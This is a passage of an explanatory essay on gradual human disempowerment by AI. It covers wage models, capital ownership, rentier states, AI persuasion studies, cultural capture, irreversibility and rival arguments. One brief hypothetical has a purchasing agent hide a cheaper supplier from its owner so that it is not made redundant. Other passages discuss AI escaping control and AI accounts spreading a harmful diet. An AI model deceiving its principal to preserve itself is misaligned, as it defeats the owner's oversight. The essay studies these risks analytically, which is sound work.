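The table keeps the amount of machinery fixed. In practice, automation makes machines more profitable, so owners build more of them, and labour becomes scarce again, which raises wages. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. With their chosen values, and assuming an endless supply of ever harder tasks, wages rise forever as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18 per cent a year. In their "business-as-usual" simulation it shrinks by 1 per cent a year, and output and wages both grow at roughly the pace of the past century.

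The inevitable collapse in wages depends on the assumption that the tasks people can do have a maximum complexity. Machines eventually reach that limit, and wages then fall however much people have saved and invested. Korinek and Suh justify the limit by noting that the human brain has finite computing power. They also simulate a sudden wave of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, but recover around the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make labour scarce again. Planning could be part of such a tail if machines never learned to do it well.

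Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Korinek and Suh's two AGI simulations reach full automation in 20 years and 5 years, timings they took from a 2023 remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Kulveit and colleagues' wage curve follows the case with a hardest task, in which wages are certain to collapse.

In one extension of the model, minerals or land are in fixed supply and earn a tenth of all income, and wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. In another, society chooses to reserve enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, to keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible.

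### Living on what the machines earn

In Korinek and Suh's model, a single household does all the work and owns all the machines, so when its wages collapse, it receives everything the machines earn. In the table, it has 11 to live on at the end, compared with 7.2 when wages peaked. This suggests an objection to the whole argument, that people could own the AI and live on its returns, as comfortable pensioners live on their investments today.

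Income from capital would protect people against absolute disempowerment if everyone owned a similar share of capital. But according to the Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth, the poorer half of American households owns only about 1 per cent of household-owned shares and investment funds. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that when nearly all income goes to capital, the distribution of capital alone will determine who is rich. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models households with different skills and savings. Automation can benefit wealthy households, even low-skilled ones, because their investments earn more as their wages fall. Poorer households in exposed jobs lack the investment income to offset lower wages.

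A falling labour share need not mean falling wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates the labour share that would maximise wages in twelve industrialised economies and finds that the actual share is higher in all of them. Technology that reduced the labour share could therefore raise wages, which workers could use to buy company shares. But according to the same paper, democratic governments could become less stable if workers do not own a significant part of the capital.

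In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo also expects wages to hold up. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts. Bottleneck work must expand for an economy to keep growing, but supplementary work can stay the same. Once AGI exists and computing is plentiful, machines come to do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may be left to people because replacing them would waste computing power.

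In that economy, nobody earns more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. If doing an architect's work takes $60,000 of computing a year, she can earn at most $60,000, and her pay doesn't rise when the economy doubles. Restrepo concludes that people would on average earn more than before AGI, while labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

His figures allow a rough estimate of when that might happen. He puts the capacity of all present computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, and that of a human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of today's computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, computers would catch up in 16 to 23 years. After that, in an economy with AGI, labour would receive less than half of all income. This estimate assumes that replacing a person takes about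 as much computing as a brain performs, which nobody has established.

Fortune (2026) reported that most human work may never be automated because it isn't important enough to replace. That is reassuring about jobs but bad for workers' influence. If people doing this supplementary work go on strike, customers lose something they enjoy, but growth by definition doesn't depend on it. People could have jobs and decent wages but no bargaining power.

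Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas workers today would start from partial automation. In the wage table, workers end with the wage they started with if the economy goes from no automation to full automation, but they lose most of their wage if it starts at 70 per cent.

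They add that AI owners' wealth could give them overwhelming political power, and that workers might then no longer receive what their work is worth. They also think the transition could be slow, because doing a job with AI may cost more than paying a person. One analysis they cite estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer vision could already do.

### Would the owners keep control?

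Even people who own plenty of capital might lose control of the economy. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues this in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025) by analogy with the Industrial Revolution. Landed aristocracies such as England's began that period with most of the capital and firm control of politics, and they seemed well placed to finance the new factories and railways. Within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force, in many countries without violence.

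Millidge thinks the landowners failed partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed. Factories grew much faster than farms, and landowners did not know which factories would succeed. They could not solve this by investing in everything, because most of the growth came from firms too new or too small for outsiders to invest in. The same is true of start-ups today, which an ordinary index fund does not include. Landowners also could not capture all the gains through rent, because industrialists knew what a site was worth to a factory and landowners did not.

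Small losses of this kind accumulate. If the original owners lose 1 per cent of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they will own about half the economy after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably keep less than 50 per cent of new value. If they kept half their share each round, they would own an eighth of the economy after three rounds.

A reader replied that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average, and others disputed whether that was true outside Britain. The reply is more about comfort than power, since Millidge expects people to live well while their share shrinks. A more serious problem with the analogy is that the industrialists who displaced the landowners were people, so humanity as a whole lost nothing. For humanity to lose as the landowners did, AI systems would have to build up fortunes of their own. No legal system lets software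 own property, and Millidge sees little economic reason to build such independent agents, though he fears that some will appear anyway.

Another reader argued that the analogy would fail if engineers could make AI systems reliably loyal. It would be as if the aristocrats had owned some share of the capital in 1800, and the same share of industrialists and workers had devoted themselves to making them richer.

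Millidge's last reason applies even if AI systems own nothing. Shareholders already have little control over the companies they invest in, because managers know far more and focus on one firm, while investors spread their attention over hundreds. If AI systems ran the firms, that gap would widen. Someone whose pension fund held shares in the garden furniture company would receive a dividend, but she would have even less chance than the owner of getting it to change its timber supplier. Ownership therefore gives people influence only if owners can give instructions and check the results. This was also the central issue in the dispute between Christiano and Critch.

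Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about owners. They argue that money now has trouble buying talent, because outstanding people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about their work than about pay. Anyone who could afford the computing could run copies of an AI system with the same ability. Capital would then buy results more easily than ever, and whoever owned it when AI replaced labour would have a permanent advantage over anyone who started with nothing. The two accounts disagree about people with large fortunes, but in both, people who have only their work to sell lose influence.

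### What a state needs people for

Governments can tax the owners and share the money out, but that makes people depend on the state. Their position then depends on what the state needs from them, which at present is their taxes, their service in the army and police, and their work as officials.

Taxes give a state a financial interest in its citizens' welfare. Suppose an extra year of school costs the state 10,000 and raises a pupil's later earnings by 1,500 a year. At a tax rate of one third, the treasury receives 500 more a year, or 20,000 over forty years of work. If AI cuts the increase in earnings to 300 a year, the treasury gets back only 4,000, which is less than the extra year cost. Parents would still want the extra year, and a government that had to win elections might keep funding it, but only because voters insisted.

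Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to people because states relied on them for money and soldiers. An economy that needed educated workers gave governments a reason to build schools, and an army recruited from the whole population gave them a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this reliance on people also helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from dictatorships into democracies over two generations.

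Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers mutinied rather than go on firing at crowds, and the tsar abdicated within a week. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese government imprisoned him and found other officers who would. Still, a ruler who needs thousands of people to carry out an order has to consider how many will obey.

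Automated forces would remove that uncertainty. Drago and Laine note that fewer people would have to go along with an order, and that whoever set the software's permissions could control the forces more tightly than custom controls soldiers. They aren't sure whether this would make coups easier, since the same software could also protect the existing government. Kulveit and colleagues add that better surveillance could let a state break up protests before they grew. No state today has an army or police force that could do without people, so this part of the argument is a forecast.

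Much less advanced technology is enough to weaken officials' discretion. A clerk at a benefits office may accept a form that arrives two days late because the applicant was in hospital. If a minister wants to be stricter, hundreds of clerks have to cooperate, and some will stall or talk to a journalist. If software makes the decisions, the minister only has to change one setting. Replacing clerks with software also removes those who favour their friends or dislike foreigners, which is a real gain, but citizens lose the chance that an official will take their side.

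### States that live on oil

Every state still needs people, but some have little need for their taxes. These rentier states live on rents, which the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, defines as income that comes from outside, takes little work to generate and goes mainly to the government. Oil income is the usual example. Hazem Beblawi, an economist who later became Egypt's prime minister, helped develop the idea of the rentier state.

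Drago and Laine base their book on a comparison between income from AI and income from minerals. Countries rich in minerals tend to be poorer and less free than one would expect, which political scientists call the "resource curse". A government that can get its money from minerals has little financial reason to educate people or listen to them. The "intelligence curse" would arise in the same way if states and companies earned their money from AI. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If the share from taxes on AI companies rose to the level of these oil shares, they write, the curse would be taking hold.

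They expect it to be stronger than the resource curse, because a country can run out of oil but not of AI, and because an oil state still needs people to staff its army and government offices. But the comparison is loose because oil revenue comes from foreign buyers, whereas AI companies would earn much of their money at home, from firms that need customers. The government would also have to collect the money from powerful companies, which might gain much of the influence that citizens lost.

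Oil income doesn't always lead to neglect. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor when their long-serving autocrats took power in the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to only 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

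Eibl and Hertog argue that some oil states are more generous than others because their rulers face greater threats. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in the middle of a rebellion, and spending on clinics and schools was one way to win people over. If they are right, an oil state's generosity still depends on its people being able to threaten its rulers. Automated police would also reduce that threat, so an AI-funded state could have less reason to be generous than Oman had.

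Norway is the most hopeful case. It has invested its oil income in a fund that holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials and a critical press before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. Norwegians also still work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show how a democracy fares when its citizens contribute almost nothing to the treasury.

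### Does oil weaken democracy?

The comparison rests on the claim that oil hinders democracy, which political scientists dispute. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, count many hundreds of books and articles on the subject. The most influential is by Michael Ross, who made the claim in 2001, and other researchers have cited it almost 4,000 times.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that much of this work compared oil-rich countries with others at about the same time. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and a country may have been authoritarian long before it produced any. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil and minerals. They found that countries did not, and that if anything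 they became more democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that this long view mixed two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil industry and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or demanded a far larger share. When Andersen and Ross adjusted Haber and Menaldo's analysis to allow for this shift, they found that after it, oil did make it harder for dictatorships to become democratic.

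If Andersen and Ross are right, the damage comes from money that reaches the government without passing through its citizens. That supports the worry about AI, and suggests that much would depend on who collected the income. If Haber and Menaldo are right, a country's earlier institutions matter more than the source of its revenue, and established democracies have less to fear. Much of the evidence concerns dictatorships that fail to become democratic, so it is little help in predicting whether a democracy would decay if its tax base changed. Rulers of oil states also needed less tax from their citizens but still relied on soldiers, police and officials, so their history doesn't show what happens when a state needs none of these people.

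### How far this has gone by 2026

The best figures on delegation by firms come from the Census Bureau's regular survey of American businesses. The share that reported using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, on an unchanged question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). That is fast growth, but most firms still reported no use. The survey doesn't measure how many decisions firms have handed over, because it counts a bakery that drafts its newsletters with a chatbot the same as a company whose software hires its staff.

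The "Canaries" study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tracks employment using records from a large American payroll company. Its August 2026 update found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so the gap concerns young workers and not the labour market as a whole. This pattern fits Drago and Laine's 2025 prediction that firms would stop hiring beginners before they dismissed anybody.

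Other explanations would also fit. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before the first popular chatbots appeared, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. A tax change that year also made software developers more expensive to employ. The original study compared workers within the same firm, which rules out a shock that affected all of a firm's staff equally, but not one that hit junior programmers hardest. When money is short, firms usually find it easiest to stop hiring beginners.

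Even if AI caused the whole gap, these figures would be weak evidence of a change in influence, because junior analysts never had much say in what their employers did. The effect on influence would come later, when firms that had trained few beginners needed experienced people who could question their software.

Labour's share of income has fallen too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8 per cent for American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The figure isn't comparable with the 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues cite, which covers the whole economy. AI can't explain most of the decline, because the share fell from above 60 per cent in the early 2000s to well below that before language models existed. Economists have also blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of very large firms.

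A lower labour share means that less of the economy's income goes to workers, so it measures one source of implicit alignment, but it doesn't measure whether people can still change what firms do. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring AI's share of output separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. No statistical office publishes these figures regularly.

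The Census Bureau's count and the payroll records would not have changed on the day the owner of the garden furniture shops found that she couldn't drop her timber supplier without asking the software.

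## Why the economy, the state and culture may not correct one another

People who noticed what was happening could push back. Workers who lose their jobs can vote, governments can tax and regulate companies, and journalists can embarrass governments. If the owner of the garden furniture shops can't change her company from the inside, a law could change it from the outside. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the economy, the state and culture often keep one another in check, but give three reasons why they might stop doing so.

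The powers that let the economy, the state and culture correct one another can be used just as easily for harm. For example, a government can use its power over companies to protect a monopoly instead of breaking it up. Cultural movements have persuaded states to write discrimination into law, and states have seized people's property and used their control of information to justify the seizures. If automated companies grew rich without needing many workers, they could spend the money on lobbyists and advertising.

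Relying on a healthy system to fix a failing one can also move the problem by weakening the healthy system. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

Finally, the same incentives act on the economy, the state and culture at the same time. Companies and ministries save money by replacing staff with AI, and a lonely person may find an AI companion more patient than the neighbours. If only companies faced this pressure, voters and officials could be secure enough to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues see early signs of the pressure in all three systems: AI companies lobby against some regulation, states compete over AI research, and some people campaign against the stigma of loving a chatbot.

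These reasons show only that correction can fail. Despite the tobacco industry's long campaign, the share of American adults who smoke fell from more than 40 per cent in the mid-1960s to little more than 10 per cent now. That correction took decades and relied on doctors, lawyers and officials whose living did not depend on tobacco. It is unclear whether enough people would have that independence if every institution depended on AI.

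### Income support, step by step

Kulveit and colleagues' main example of a shifted burden is state support for people whose jobs AI has taken. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that five million workers each pay 12,000 a year in tax and use public services worth 8,000. The treasury gains 4,000 a year from each, so a government that drove them to emigrate would lose money. Companies then automate their jobs. The five million can still vote, and they elect a government that pays each of them 20,000 a year from a tax on the ten largest AI companies.

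| Per person, per year | Working | On income support |
|---|---|---|
| **Tax paid** | 12,000 | 0 |
| **Public services used** | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| **Income support received** | 0 | 20,000 |
| **Treasury's gain or loss** | +4,000 | −28,000 |

This works as an economic repair, because people can pay their rent and buy kitchens, which gives firms a reason to keep making kitchens. But the treasury now saves 28,000 whenever one of these people emigrates, so it no longer has a financial reason to keep them.

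The government has also gained power over the people who live on its payments. Suppose a minister proposes to stop the payments for a year to anyone who joins an unauthorised march. When the marchers had jobs, the state could fine them, but it did not control their wages. Now the minister can cut off their whole income by changing a database entry, and each cut saves the treasury 20,000.

Meanwhile, the companies have become more important to the government. The support costs 100 billion a year, or 10 billion per company. If one company threatens to move abroad, ministers must find 10 billion elsewhere or cut every payment by 2,000, so they will listen carefully to that company.

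Voters might respond by strengthening democracy, for instance by requiring a referendum before any change to the payments. That would stop the minister from acting alone, but the result would depend on what voters believe, and the companies could pay for AI systems that try to change those beliefs. The burden would have moved from the economy to the state, and then to culture. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues are unsure whether direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run. If voters then asked the state to regulate AI-made media, ministers would gain power over what people read, and the burden would return to the state.

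Pensioners are the best evidence against this argument. Millions of retired people in rich countries live mainly on state payments, and politicians rarely dare to cut those payments because pensioners vote in large numbers. So depending on the state doesn't necessarily make people powerless. But pensioners live among working adults who pay taxes, serve in the police and expect to draw a pension themselves. No democracy has yet had most of its adults living on money from a few companies, and the evidence from oil states, which come closest, is mixed.

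### Ideas that can spread without believers

The referendum depends on culture, by which Kulveit and colleagues mean beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media. They draw on research that treats culture as a kind of evolution, in which recipes, prayers and conspiracy theories compete for people who will adopt them and pass them on. Ideas can spread by helping the people who hold them or by exploiting their weaknesses. Until now, every idea has needed people to spread it, so an idea that ruined the people who held it lost its means of spreading. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, required celibacy, so they could grow only by converting adults and taking in children. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have a handful today.

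Invented numbers can illustrate this limit. If each follower of a harmful diet wins over one other person every two years, but becomes too ill to continue after 18 months on average, then each follower recruits only 0.75 others, and the number of followers halves about every four years.

Suppose someone sets up AI accounts to promote the diet. Because the accounts don't get ill, they keep attracting 2,000 new followers a year, however many followers do. The diet then settles at about 12,000 followers instead of dying out, with 8,000 people falling ill each year and as many replacing them.

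AI systems can also write the material and decide who sees it. A system that summarises the news for a million readers favours stories it can summarise easily, and writers who want those readers will learn to write for it, as many already write for search engines. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up these changes. People took years to become wary of spam and social media addiction, and AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them.

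Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile character from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the articles became part of the text used to train later models. Other companies' models can now reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say the actual harm was small. People also still had much influence over the character, since users and journalists spread it and companies now usually adjust their models to keep it from appearing.

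AI systems also depend on someone to pay for their computing, so the diet's accounts would disappear if their owner stopped paying. The old limit on harmful ideas would therefore weaken but not vanish, unless AI systems earned enough to pay for their own computing. An idea would still have to benefit whoever paid, but that need not be one of the people it harmed.

### Does the spiral begin with culture?

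In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that the spiral of disempowerment begins in culture. A meme, in the original sense, is an idea that spreads by copying. In memetic capture, AI systems gradually take over how communities produce, choose, pass on and dispute ideas, until culture no longer responds to people and they can't tell that anything has changed. AI systems make more of the stories and pictures, decide which reach an audience, and replace some of the friends, teachers and therapists with whom people work out what they value. Sahoo considers this last change the most profound.

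According to Sahoo, a distorted culture leads to distorted politics, which leads to bad economic regulation. That speeds up the adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. Culture matters most because its loss is hard to notice. Someone who can't find work knows that something is wrong, but someone whose wishes have changed only notices that she wants different things.

The concealment argument offers a reason why complaints might never come, but it is hard to test. If contentment can be a symptom of capture, a survey that finds people content cannot show whether they have been captured. Researchers would need a comparison, such as one between similar towns that adopted AI companions at different times. Sahoo presents no new data and cites only one work, from 2014, for a sweeping claim about what social media algorithms have done to elections and public trust.

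Economic loss can be just as hard to see, because incomes may rise under relative disempowerment. But people do sometimes notice cultural harm. Many parents objected to what social media was doing to their children, and since December 2025 Australian law has required the major platforms to keep under-sixteens from having accounts. In that case the state responded to a complaint about culture, but the law took effect more than a decade after most teenagers had joined social media.

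### Champions against chatbots

It is easier to test whether AI systems can change people's minds than to test for memetic capture. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

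The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with control |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary members of the public** | 4.7 points |
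| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 points |
| **Winners of a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 points |
| **Elite debaters** | 8.3 points |
| **Elite debaters after coaching** | 9.7 points |
| **AI** | about 13 points |

The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

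In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites separate experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which AI agents persuaded voters mainly by presenting facts and evidence.

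The effect mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers who gave the conversation their attention, which voters seldom do. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

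The most important result for the argument about culture may be that the AI did as well as it did without believing anything. A party that wanted to talk to a million voters used to need thousands of people willing to speak for it, and they could refuse if its policies became too ugly. AI speakers would remove that limit. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the companies that supply the AI could decide which positions it argues for, and so gain influence even if both sides of a debate had equal access to it.

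The researchers also see possible benefits. Cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with rich rivals, and fact-filled conversations could leave citizens better informed if the facts are true. The AI systems in these experiments argued for what the researchers told them to, and nobody lost control of them. The study therefore shows that money could gain more influence over opinion, but not who would use that influence.

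### When switching off costs too much

People might be unable to reverse gradual disempowerment even after recognising it as a mistake. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explain how that could happen without any AI system resisting. Once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI to keep up. Like Boudreaux, Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose the skills to take over. They add that essential services come to depend on systems that nobody can remove without causing a collapse, and they compare this to the power grid, which a country could not shut down without immense harm. A country that removed AI from its defences would also be exposed to rivals that had not.

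For the insurer whose software proposes payments, the cost of going back to human reviewers grows over time. In the first month, it could have moved the nineteen reviewers back to their old desks. Ten years later, the reviewers have retired, garages send in their estimates in a format that only software reads, and customers expect their money within the hour. Switching the software off would leave 800 claims a day unpaid. Each step saved money, and the cost of going back never appeared in the accounts because nobody tried to do it.

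But a society can depend on a technology and still change how it works. In 1886, the track gauge in the American South did not match the North's, so railway workers moved one rail along about 11,500 miles of Southern track in roughly two days. No one could have abolished the railways that week, but they could be changed because the companies agreed on a date and thousands of workers knew how to move a rail. The insurer could likewise replace its software with a rival's.

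Dependence on AI would therefore be irreversible only if people could neither do without AI systems nor change them piece by piece. That could happen if every available system had the same fault, if only AI systems understood how the parts fitted together, or if no company or country dared to go first. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a series of sensible decisions could lead to this state, but they offer no evidence on how far any society has moved towards it.

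### Machine-breakers, screenwriters and other brakes

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenarios described by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh leave out half of what happens when a technology disrupts a society. Jedlička finds that both include positive feedback, which amplifies a change, but none of the negative feedback that would counteract it. People appear in them as onlookers while one loss leads to the next.

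People have often resisted technological and economic change. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opposition to industrial capitalism later grew into mass movements that changed twentieth-century politics. Jedlička sees signs of a similar response to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, which won limits on studios' use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were.

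Psychological resistance can also slow disempowerment. According to reactance theory, people who feel they are losing a freedom they value become motivated to win it back. Someone who grew up with an AI tutor that corrected every sentence might come to love it or reject such machines altogether. Jedlička imagines political camps forming around these two reactions, with people whose income depends on AI on one side and those it has displaced on the other. He also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

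Predictions can also change what happens. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. A widely believed warning about AI could instead prevent what it predicts, and the calls in 2026 for slower development suggest that some people take such warnings seriously. Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which responses to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

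Jedlička's charge is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and revolt and explain why each might weaken. But they say little about how a conflict would unfold, and they tend to assume that the state would win. Jedlička's history is also less reassuring than it looks. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the Luddites failed to stop the machines. The screenwriters won after a strike of nearly five months because the studios still needed scripts. Where resistance succeeded, the resisters usually had something the other side needed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that leverage.

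Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, for decades or permanently, and that people could lose control of cognitively superior AI for good even while living peacefully alongside it. He offers his mechanisms as a way to widen the range of possible futures, not as a prediction. A society could even spend years on the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe before unrest broke out. His objection therefore weakens the claim that disempowerment would be smooth more than the claim that it could happen.

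### Would people use good AI to undo the damage?

In a comment on Christiano's *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argues that a state in which people have lost some control but not all of it is unstable. If people have AI that is fairly well aligned with them, they will quickly use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as feeds that manipulate readers into clicking. If they have already lost the power to reverse such harms, they will keep losing control until almost none is left. He therefore expects one extreme or the other, although he can imagine a patchwork in which AI systems take over some countries while people remain in charge of others.

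The newspaper app shows how a reversal might work. A reader tells her own assistant to skip stories about feuding neighbours and to warn her when the bus timetable changes. The editor's system still ranks the feud stories at the top, but its ranking no longer determines what she reads. If enough readers did this, the feud stories would stop getting clicks. This would require no law, and nobody would have to understand the ranking system.

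The repair depends on the assistant working for her. An assistant supplied by the newspaper or an advertiser may pass the quarrels on. She also has to want the change, and on Sahoo's account her wishes might have shifted along with the feed. Asking AI to improve AI has a similar problem, since people would have to judge whether the improvement was real. If they could judge that reliably, they would still have much of the control they had supposedly lost.

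Better advice also doesn't remove the pressure of competition. In the game between two firms that can review or delegate, an honest adviser would tell each manager that both firms would be better off if both reviewed, but that her own firm would still gain by delegating. An adviser that could prove to each firm what the other was doing, and help them write an agreement that a regulator would allow, might solve this problem. Shulman's optimism is therefore better justified for harms that individuals can avoid by themselves than for harms that rivals must cooperate to avoid.

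### What each side would have to show

Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that people lose the ability to correct institutions before they use it. Good evidence would be a case in which people noticed a harm, organised against it and failed because the institution no longer needed them, rather than because the public was divided or their argument was weak. Evidence from several systems at once would be stronger, because the argument depends on their failing together. A first step would be to measure repeatedly, over years as automation spread, how long a popular demand takes to change a law or a company's policy.

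Jedlička would have to show that resistance can work when the people resisting have little to withhold. Some historical cases support his view. In 1977, more than a hundred disabled Americans and their supporters occupied a federal office building in San Francisco for over three weeks, until the government signed rules against discrimination in programmes that received federal money. The protesters had little economic power, but neighbours and unions brought them food, reporters covered the occupation, and the official who signed the rules was a person who could feel embarrassed. So he would need cases in which resistance worked even though machines made many of the decisions.

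Shulman's argument holds only if AI becomes good enough to repair the damage while people can still recognise it, agree on a repair, and carry it out against companies and states that profit from leaving things as they are. News feeds that rank stories by clicks offer an early test. They have annoyed readers for more than a decade, and AI assistants can already read a newspaper on someone's behalf. If most people with such an assistant keep the old feed, widespread access to helpful AI may not be enough to repair the damage.

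## Whether the risk remains if language models never plan well

Shulman expects people to repair the damage with good AI, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that nobody will be able to. Both assume that AI becomes very capable. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might instead become cheap, fast and accurate at work that a computer can check, but never learn to manage long projects with unclear goals. In that case, only part of the argument for gradual disempowerment would still hold.

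### Three abilities

The garden furniture company's purchasing agent can compare two timber quotes in a minute, a short task that a person could do in fifteen minutes and anybody could check. Buying the company's timber for a whole year takes long-term task planning. The agent would have to forecast demand, spread contracts over the seasons, notice in March that its January choice was a mistake, and change course without being told to. It would be planning against people if it hid a cheaper supplier from the owner because switching would make the agent redundant.

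Planning against people requires all the abilities needed to plan long tasks, plus hidden aims. A system can be excellent at planning tasks without hidden aims. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for about two decades, and delivery companies use software to plan routes, but both work within rules that people fixed in advance. Narrow systems like these would still exist if language models never planned well.

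A poor planner differs from a myopic system because it may give later results full weight and still fail to bring them about. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs gave plenty of weight to future profit and kept prices high without forming anything a manager would recognise as a plan.

### What each mechanism needs

The table gives the minimum ability each mechanism of gradual disempowerment seems to need. The entries are inferences from how the mechanisms work, and nobody has tested them as a set.

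| Mechanism | Least ability needed | What able task planning would add |
|---|---|---|
| **Competition to delegate** | Short tasks | Firms could hand over management as well as routine work |
| **Proxy drift** | Short tasks | Systems could pursue a proxy for years instead of one click at a time |
| **Nominal oversight** | Short tasks in large numbers | Proposals could become too intricate for a reviewer to judge |
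| **Lost dependence on people** | Short tasks for part of the loss, long task planning for most of it | Firms and states could run without most workers and officials |
| **Failed correction** | Short tasks to delay it, probably long task planning to prevent it for good | People might be unable to replace the systems piece by piece |

None of the mechanisms depends on a system that plans against people. The evidence is strongest for proxy drift and nominal oversight, where the harm has come from systems doing one small thing very often, as in the 2010 crash and at the software company whose reviewers couldn't keep up.

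Competition also pushes companies to automate routine work, since a shop that reprices within the hour can take customers from one that needs a week. But if AI systems can't plan long tasks, that pressure doesn't extend beyond routine work. In Critch's scenario, the directors could give up their board meetings only because the automated chief executive could run the company without them.

If language models never plan well, the risk that governments stop depending on people changes most. A ministry could automate its forms and still need officials to decide what to do when a flood makes the forms irrelevant. An army could buy drones that recognise targets and still need officers to run a campaign. Those officials and officers could stall, resign or refuse, so the government would have to keep some people on its side, though possibly far fewer than now.

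### Where planning stands at the end of 2026

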